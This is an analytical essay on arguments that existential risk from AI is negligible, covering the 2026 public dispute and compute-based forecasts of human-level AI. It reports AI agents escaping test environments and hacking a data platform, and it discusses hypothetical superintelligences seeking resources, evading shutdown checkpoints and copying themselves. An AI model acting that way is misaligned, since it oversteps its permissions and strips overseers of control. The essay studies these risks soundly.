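# Arguments that existential risk from AI is negligible, and the premises on which they rest

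## The claim that AI poses almost no existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects, including through a lasting loss of human control over the future. Many researchers, including some who build the most advanced systems, think the chance is large enough to call for laws, treaties or a slowdown. Others think it is too small to matter. They usually reject a premise of an argument for danger and conclude that there is little or nothing to fear. How well this supports their conclusion depends on what the argument for danger is, and on how strongly the failure of one argument suggests that the danger is small.

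### What the words mean

The definition above covers more than extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia. The paper itself uses the term mainly for extinction, since most of the public debate concerns it. Under the wider definition, proving that AI could never cause human extinction would not be enough to show that the risk is negligible, because people might survive but no longer decide anything important.

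Human-level intelligence is the ability to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Many writers call a machine with this ability artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or multiplication.

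A critic of "AI doom" may be making any of four claims, and they are easy to run together:

1. The risk is unproven. Nobody has produced good evidence for it.
2. The risk is low. Its probability is small, say one in a hundred or one in a thousand.
3. The risk is negligible. Its probability is so low that people can ignore it in their decisions, despite the size of the harm.
4. The risk is impossible. Its probability is zero.

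An impossible risk is negligible, and a negligible risk is low, but neither implication holds in reverse. An unproven risk could be any size, just as a bridge that no engineer has inspected could be unsafe. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, so a risk of one in a thousand can be low without being negligible. Gowers does not know how worried to be, and gives that as a reason for having joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Joining such a panel is a coherent response to a risk one regards as unproven, and nearly the opposite of dismissing it.

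Two surveys of AI risk sceptics make a similar distinction. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, separate "denialism", which treats the possibility of harm as negligible, from "skepticism", which accepts that AI can do harm but doubts the extent. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reserves "denier" for people who reject every concern about AI, including concern about systems already in use. These labels are not neutral, since both surveys are written from the side that is worried about AI and compare their opponents to people who deny climate change. The 2023 survey also sorts objections by the kind of mistake it thinks each one makes. Yampolskiy concedes that "skepticism" is a fair word for doubts about future superintelligent machines, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such machines.

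### The two-premise argument and the reply to it

People who think the risk negligible often describe the case for danger like this:

1. Enough computing power will yield machines with human-level intelligence (the computing-power premise).
2. Machines that intelligent would outcompete humans and replace them, as a fitter species displaces a weaker one (the displacement premise).
3. So if people keep adding computing power, machines will in the end replace humans.

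Each premise has its critics. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer could match human intelligence, which would defeat the computing-power premise. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that people breed AI much as they breed domestic animals, which would undercut the displacement premise. To get from either objection to "there is almost no risk", a sceptic needs a second argument:

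1. AI threatens humanity's existence only if the computing-power premise and the displacement premise are both true (the dependence claim).
2. At least one of them is false.
3. So AI does not threaten humanity's existence.

The computing-power premise and the displacement premise belong to the argument for danger. The case for negligible risk rests on both premises failing and on the dependence claim, which the sceptic has to supply and defend. The dependence claim is the part sceptics most often leave unstated, probably because refuting an argument feels so much like refuting its conclusion.

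A little probability makes the gap visible. Write *D* for the case in which both premises are true, and *X* for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*X* given not-*D*) × P(not-*D*)

Evidence against either premise lowers P(*D*) and so shrinks the first term, but it does not show that the second term is small. The dependence claim makes the second term zero by setting P(*X* given not-*D*) to zero. Once a sceptic has established that claim, the risk can be no larger than P(*D*). Finding a premise doubtful then shows only that the risk may be low, and calling the risk negligible requires near-certainty that a premise fails.

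Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, makes a general version of the dependence claim. He argues that doomsday scenarios are long chains of if-then steps, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse" (quoted in Yampolskiy). This is true of any single chain, and long chains deserve suspicion because the probabilities of their steps multiply. But breaking one chain removes the danger only if there are no others. Yampolskiy answers that many separate paths lead to a dangerous AI, and he gives most weight to the possibility that somebody builds one on purpose.

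The academic literature contains more than one argument for danger. Swoboda and colleagues find two main routes to extinction. In the first, people misuse AI, for example when a small group gets expert help from it with a lethal pathogen, or lose control of it by accident. The AI need not be as intelligent as a person. In the second, a very capable system pursues goals that clash with human ones. The argument for this route starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what we want a machine to do. It adds instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain resources, and the possibility that AI improves itself until people can no longer correct it. This argument doesn't require machines to breed, compete or evolve, or assume that computing power alone produces intelligence. Because the two-premise argument is only one of several, the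 dependence claim needs a defense.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

The question moved from academic debate to mainstream news in September 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, had announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked the data platform Hugging Face. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that developers of the technology sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

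The posts reached more than 100 million people within days. According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, the last four months or so at Anthropic, and told an interviewer that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Several colleagues and rivals backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. In a poll of about 2,300 people, 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten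 humanity's survival. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that figure but notes that critics accuse the polling firm of asking leading questions.

All this evidence is testimony. It shows fairly well what some people inside the laboratories believe, and it counts against the theory that the fear is a sales pitch. But it includes very little about how AI would cause extinction. The sceptics who answered Coxon raised this omission, though they did not all reach the same conclusion.

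Yann LeCun goes furthest. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind current AI, and now runs AMI Labs. He is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In the interview, "zero concerns" referred to the summer's break-ins, which he blames on badly designed test environments and calls entirely preventable. In Seoul on October 12, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity, because outside mathematics and software they mostly reproduce what people already know. He also argued that AI advances gradually, in many fields at once, so no all-powerful machine can appear overnight.

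These reasons cover less than the confident conclusion drawn from them. The first concerns only today's systems. LeCun himself wants an entirely new kind of AI that understands its surroundings and predicts what to do next, so his doubts do not rule out machine intelligence built another way. The second is an argument against a sudden takeover, but a slow loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe under the wider definition.

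Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes a more limited claim than his reputation suggests. Much of the reasoning in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, is about the near term, as the title indicates. He argues that machines are not trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and that they are not superintelligent, though he presumes they eventually will be. His main objection is that even if a machine had both the motive and the superintelligence, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human, against opponents who know how to fight a war. He says he has never seen a careful answer, and he finds the extinction story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* weak.

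The question is a good one, and hard to answer for anyone who speaks of literal extinction. But the lack of a scenario only leaves the risk unproven, and a 2030 deadline leaves the risk by 2060 largely unaddressed. Marcus also doesn't think AI is safe. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that a few weeks later he warned on television that AI will lead to deaths and that the companies cannot be left to police themselves.

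The science writer Philip Ball attacks the way people talk about the risk. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) writes that Hubinger's 10% "seems plucked out of thin air" and that Coxon, when CNN asked him for a scenario, could only point to the OpenAI hack. Ball accepts that both men are sincere. In his October essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He says the industry has set the terms of debate and taught the public to treat its engineers as oracles. Even if all of this is correct, a number with no derivation is as poor evidence for a risk of one in a million as it is for a 10% risk. Despite his titles, Ball's case supports the conclusion that the risk is unproven, not that it is negligible.

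Others fall in between. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, says superintelligence is "not absurd" but is a science-fiction term that does harm once it dominates public discussion. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan says the real risks lie elsewhere. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote an open letter listing reasons why AI might not be so dangerous, and the blogger Scott Alexander answered it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). Pinker returned to the subject in late November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

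Franzen, a technology journalist, is one of the few who reason directly about what a superhuman machine would do. He believes that any AI strong enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if one did turn hostile, people would have comparably powerful friendly AIs on their side. The first claim, if true, would defeat the displacement premise, but it assumes that intelligence brings good will. Instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt this, because a machine could understand what humans value and still seek their resources. With the second claim, he concedes that a hostile AI might arise and counts on the friendly ones to defeat it.

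### Three popular arguments in premise form

Much of what sceptics say in the press follows a few patterns. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three of these as explicit arguments and tested each premise. They did not attribute the full reasoning to any one critic.

Proponents of the distraction argument claim that talk about existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they lobby for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that do not exist. Marcus, for example, complains that investors put in billions more every time somebody predicts the end of the world. Proponents conclude that such talk distracts from the harm that AI does now. Ball lists fraud, deepfakes and breaches of copyright among the neglected harms.

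Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the causal claims in the distraction argument. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts. Their evidence stops in 2024, before extinction dominated the news for weeks, and evidence from the autumn of 2026 might look different. Even a sound distraction argument would concern priorities and motives rather than the size of the risk, because a real threat can also distract from other problems.

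The argument from human frailty has more steps:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed, ignorance or bad regulation.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

LeCun's account of the break-ins also blames human failings, since the agents did what people had asked and people had built the insecure containers. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks come from such failings but doubt that all do, since researchers who each behave sensibly might together produce something dangerous. A defender can answer that this is a collective failing, but then every technological accident counts as human frailty and the argument's first step becomes trivial. Swoboda and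 colleagues also suspect that finding out which failings matter would require studying the very scenarios that the argument is meant to set aside.

The conclusion is again about where to spend money and attention. If human failings cause the risk, it grows with how common they are, and most people would agree that recklessness and greed are common. To show that the risk is small, the argument also needs the premise that humanity will overcome these failings in time.

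The checkpoints argument is the only one of the three that bears on probability. Its proponents accept that superintelligence may come and may have goals that conflict with ours. But they argue that it could destroy humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it runs on, automated the whole economy, gave it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failed to switch it off, and that people can intervene at each point. Pinker gave the shortest version in a 2018 book, where his answer to a doomsday computer is "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues added in 2023 that a superintelligence would need humans for power and chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive.

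Swoboda and colleagues doubt the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. They argue that a machine far better than people at planning and persuasion would hack its way to whatever it lacked and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. This argument depends heavily on a definition that grants the machine whatever abilities it needs. It is much weaker when applied to a system that is only as able as a person, or one that is superhuman in some fields and poor in others. Their doubts about the first checkpoint, refusing to build a dangerous machine, are stronger because they rest on how people behave. People would have to recognize the danger in advance and then hold each other to their refusal. New abilities have surprised developers before, and when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no laboratory joined.

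The argument shows only that people *can* stop a catastrophe. For the risk to be negligible, they must be almost certain to do so. The OpenAI hack is a modest test of this difference. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose analysis Ball reports, engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and mistakenly left the model a route to the internet. They could have shut it down at any moment had they been paying attention. Ball fairly takes this as proof that the AI was never out of control, but the engineers still left a checkpoint open and unwatched.

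Yampolskiy sorts several dozen objections into six groups. Many concern priorities, bias or ethics, such as the claims that the danger is too far off, that other problems come first, or that the people who worry do not write code. All of these could be true even if the risk were high. Most of the objections that would imply a lower risk are in the technical group. One is that drives for self-preservation and control do not emerge unless a programmer puts them in, which challenges the displacement premise. Another is that superintelligence is impossible. That alone would not refute the computing-power premise, which is only that computing power will make machines as intelligent as people.

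## Why computing power was expected to yield human-level intelligence

In the early 1970s most AI researchers thought they already had enough computing power. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote in many essays that existing computers were adequate and that the field instead needed major theoretical advances. His student Hans Moravec came to disagree while trying to make a computer see in three dimensions. The laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for that one task, let alone for the work of a whole nervous system. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that colleagues found his first estimate of the power needed "horribly pessimistic". The computing-power premise grew out of Moravec's view.

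### Moravec's estimate

Moravec needed a way to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. He chose the retina, because neuroscientists understood it fairly well and roboticists had written programs that did something similar. The calculation in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, runs as follows:

1. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It does this about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections per second.
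2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. So matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. So matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second (a one followed by fourteen zeros).

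The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, quotes a later version in which Moravec scaled by weight. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain weighs 1,500 grams, so he multiplied his estimate for the retina by 75,000 and rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS.

The fourth step is the weakest because it assumes that brain tissue does as much computing as the same amount of retinal tissue, though the two have different functions and differently sized neurons. When Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead, in the 1980s, he got a tenth of the later figure.

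Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked through chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two closely matched. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, one-three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

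His better evidence was historical. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became vastly cheaper, but AI researchers' budgets for them shrank about as fast, and their programs kept running at around 1 MIPS, which Moravec rated as barely insect power. After 1990 the computing power available to researchers doubled every year. Programs began to read text and recognize speech, and robots drove across the country. "Seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting," he wrote. On this account, weak computers had made the ideas look worse than they were. Similarly, many of the methods behind modern deep learning were decades old when faster computers made them competitive.

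### What became of the dates

Moravec changed his dates as he revised his estimates of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence. In 1974 he thought 10¹² operations per second would be enough, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo program could reach it in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected 10¹³ in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ and predicted that home computers would meet it before 2030. But Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which machines of that power would start to rival people.

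Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the best-known forecast of this kind. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, and predicted that AI would reach human level in 2029.

Moravec predicted hardware progress well. By 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and gaming cards costing around $2,000 have since reached about the same speed. The price Kurzweil predicted for 2020 was too low by a factor of roughly a thousand, and the date he predicted for human-level AI has not yet arrived.

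Computers exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power without reaching human-level intelligence. In 2012 Japan's K computer performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times his estimate, and its successor Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Neither machine thought like a person, because nobody had a program that would make it do so. By 1998 Moravec no longer expected anyone to use a scarce supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so he thought human-level AI would not arrive until machines were cheap. That could partly explain the delay, but it no longer applies, because companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI alone.

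### How much computing would match a brain

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. His *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) compared four methods of estimating it and drew on conversations with more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. This assumes that the same range covers learning, and that the brain's slower and less precise forms of signaling add little to it. He thinks both assumptions are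 reasonable but says the science is far from settled.

Carlsmith objects to the second method, Moravec's, because the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith takes this as evidence that the estimate from counting signals is too low, but considers the evidence weak, partly because such networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

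The third method starts from the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the same power could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. This is not a strict upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary FLOP. He examined only briefly the fourth method, which compares how fast brains and computers move information around.

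Carlsmith concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do whatever the brain can do. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. Both figures are for running a finished system, and they assume "the right software, which may be very hard to create."

One chip now reaches the first figure. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit for comparing AI hardware, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in AI work, and newer chips do several times more. According to *Colossus 2*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers, the site held the equivalent of about 1,475,000 H100s in November 2026. That is around 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, enough for 1.5 million brains on Carlsmith's best guess. It also exceeds the level he thought the task was very unlikely to need.

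What Colossus 2 can do depends on the models it runs, so this arithmetic does not imply that it contains 1.5 million minds. An H100 bought in 2022 runs much better models today than it did when it was new, although its circuits have not changed. Carlsmith points out that a computer is also limited by its memory and the rate at which it can read from that memory, not just by its processing speed.

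### How much computing would train one

Moravec treated the program as something that people would have to supply separately. In modern AI, computing power produces much of the software as well as running it. Developers train a neural network by running it a huge number of times on examples and adjusting it after each batch, and the result is software that nobody would have known how to write. This allows a stronger version of the premise, that a developer with enough compute for *training* could get a machine as capable as a person without understanding how intelligence works.

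Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried in 2020 to estimate how much that would be. Her target was "transformative" AI, a model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She reasoned that the human brain is already a general intelligence and asked how much computation went into "training" it. Because there is no single answer, she used several, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each. The table compares her figures, taken from a summary by Epoch AI, with the largest training run for which an estimate exists. That run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data.

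| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Multiple of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% | 100,000 |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 1 million |
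| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 30 million |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% | 10 billion |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 100 trillion |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each doing on average as much computation as a nematode worm. A brain running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times as large, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

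By this simple multiplication, GPT-6 Astra was trained with over 900 times the computation of a human upbringing. Other recent models may have used more, since about half of the notable models have no estimate. If such a model still falls short of a person, the cause must be something other than too little computation, such as the training method or the data, or else Carlsmith's figure for the brain is too low.

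The anchors assume the training methods of 2020, and Cotra's forecast went wrong by underestimating how fast those methods would improve. She put even odds on transformative AI by about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she expected better methods to make each unit of compute about 30% more effective per year, and the actual gain was nearer 200%. When one analyst put corrected figures into an updated version of her model, the date moved to about 2030.

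If methods improved threefold every year from 2020 to 2026, one FLOP in 2026 accomplished as much as about 700 in 2020. GPT-6 Astra's training would then count as roughly 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP on Cotra's scale, well above the lifetime anchor but about 1/150 of the next one. This estimate is rough because the rate of improvement varies a lot by task. Still, it shows how much a hardware-based forecast depends on progress in methods, which Cotra said was the part of her model she had spent the least time on.

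### The argument from evolution

Cotra's largest anchor draws on an older argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which runs in outline:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by a mechanical process and without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
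3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Moravec compared developing human-level AI to developing the airplane, because birds and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built one. Engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight, so their search ought to need fewer attempts.

One defense of the second step is that people could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any moment. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ in total, and other animals might bring that to 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of evolution with this many neurons in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs (the requirements per neuron that they list imply a low end nearer 10³⁴). Colossus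 2 is billions of times too slow for even the lowest of these figures.

Engineers could skip most of the work that natural selection did. Much of it went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and selection favored intelligence only where the benefits of a bigger brain outweighed the extra food it required. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether skipping this work would reduce the computing power needed by five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or twenty-five, and they doubted that the reduction would be enough.

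The other, less exact defense is that if a blind process produced intelligence, the problem can't be all that hard, and capable engineers will probably solve it in their own way. Shulman and Bostrom object that observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that humans evolved may be almost no evidence of how difficult that was. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, it would still appear somewhere in a large enough universe, and the creatures who had it would see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved easily.

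How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption holds that your existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers like you. There would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this view overwhelmingly favors the theory that it does. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion drawn from so little evidence. The main rival view holds that you should reason only as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. You then can't use your existence to decide which theory is right, so you need evidence that the selection effect could not have produced.

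Other intelligent animals provide some evidence that evolving intelligence is not extremely improbable, because the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors got past every obstacle. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also developed impressive intelligence on their own branches. The evolution of a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is therefore probably not a fluke. Timing adds a little more evidence. If evolution had needed a long series of wildly improbable steps, the planets that succeeded would mostly have done so just before they became uninhabitable, whereas Earth may have had another billion habitable years. The models behind this reasoning allow only a handful of very hard steps, and probably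 no more than one since the human line split from that of chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom point out gaps in these arguments. Nervous systems evolved only once, so luck could have played a large part in their evolution. Perhaps no amount of further evolution would turn an octopus's way of thinking into human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely.

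The objection concerns only how hard intelligence is to find. Human intelligence proves that physical matter can be intelligent, even if it arose through a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident. Today's developers also do not search from scratch as evolution did. They train their models on an enormous amount of writing by humans, whose intelligence has already evolved.

### Three strengths of the premise

People who say that enough computing power will yield human-level intelligence may mean any of three things:

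- **Compute is necessary.** No program would reach human level on weak hardware.
- **Compute is sufficient.** Methods that people already have would reach human level if they ran on a large enough scale.
- **Compute speeds discovery.** Human-level intelligence needs methods that nobody has yet, and more computing power helps people find them.

Moravec held the first and third claims. He thought the computers of his day were far too weak, but he also wrote that the growing computer "would be a platform to evolve the algorithms", which suggests he didn't think hardware alone was enough. McCarthy denied the first claim. Cotra's anchors put the second in numbers by estimating how much compute would be enough with the methods of 2020. Her forecast is better evidence for the third, because methods improved much faster than she had assumed while AI companies were buying computers on an unprecedented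 scale. The timing doesn't prove that the computers caused the improvement, though more computing power does make ideas easier to test.

Even if computing power is necessary for human-level machines, that alone gives no reason to expect them. A brick house needs bricks, but piling up bricks does not build one. If anything, the need for computing power is mildly reassuring, because a government that controlled the supply of chips could then control the danger.

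Taken literally, the two-premise argument needs sufficiency, since it moves straight from more computing power to human-level machines. Most attacks on the premise target this version, which is the easiest of the three to doubt. But the displacement premise requires only that such machines arrive, whether through scale alone or through a new idea found with the help of a large computer. The third version is therefore enough to support the argument for danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in extinction from AI, rejected Cotra's whole method on similar grounds, as he expected researchers to find a new approach long before the old one succeeded.

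A late discovery could even be more dangerous than an early one. The Foresight Institute's page raises the possibility that someone will find the missing idea when the hardware to run it is already cheap and plentiful. The world would then go from having no human-level machines to having many almost at once, with little time to adapt.

So a sceptic who shows that today's methods will never reach human level, at any scale, refutes the second version but not the third. To refute the first premise of the argument for danger, the sceptic must show that people will almost certainly never find a program that reaches human level. The surest way to do that is to prove that no such program can exist.

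## Arguments that no computer could match human intelligence

A proof that no program could match human intelligence would show that the computing-power premise is false, whatever hardware or methods people later invent. Together with the dependence claim, it would imply that the existential risk from AI is zero. Evidence about the limits of current machines could not show that the risk is zero. Several philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have offered arguments that no program could match human intelligence, the oldest more than sixty years ago.

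### The brain as a complex system

The most detailed recent argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keep the core argument of the 2022 original. In the foreword to that first edition, Landgrebe and Smith set it out roughly as follows:

1. A machine as intelligent as a person would require a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system.
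2. To emulate a system in software, people need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So a machine as intelligent as a person is impossible.

They mean "impossible" in the strict mathematical sense, as in the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. They also think no machine will ever have the general abilities of a crow.

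"Complex" is a technical term here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behavior people can calculate from equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control. A complex system, such as the weather or a living body, gains and loses parts, and different kinds of parts interact in different ways. Several physical forces act in it at once, and a supply of energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium. Its behavior depends on its surroundings and is non-ergodic, and tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

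Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base their argument mainly on this last property. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Across all players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a player who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,000 and the typical player has about 50 cents.

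The connection to AI runs through the way developers train a model. They adjust it to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

average error = (1/*n*) × the sum of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over all the examples

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer and ℓ measures the size of the mistake. A low average ℓ on the examples predicts good performance later only if the later cases come from the same distribution. The argument is that human life keeps producing cases from a new distribution, so no collection of past data can prepare a machine for it.

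The mathematics shows that a trained model has no guarantee of working in a changed world, not that it must fail there. People have no guarantee either, since their evolution and experience also come only from the past. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond well to a new situation without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. But they are materialists, so they must accept that something physical in the brain produces these responses, and they do not identify anything there that a computer could not reproduce. Their example of a non-ergodic gamble does not help, because a few lines of code can simulate it, and they acknowledge that it is too simple to represent real complex systems.

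Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, splits the third step, that nobody can model a complex system well enough, into the claims that people currently know no mathematical method for doing so and that no such method can exist. The argument needs the second claim, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the first. The book often refers to "known" or "existing" mathematics. On future mathematics, it cites the pessimism of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg but gives no impossibility proof like the one for the halting problem.

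In the University at Buffalo's press release for the first edition, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, respond with the conjecture that human mathematical ability can capture only regularities, and that this limit is almost certainly biological.

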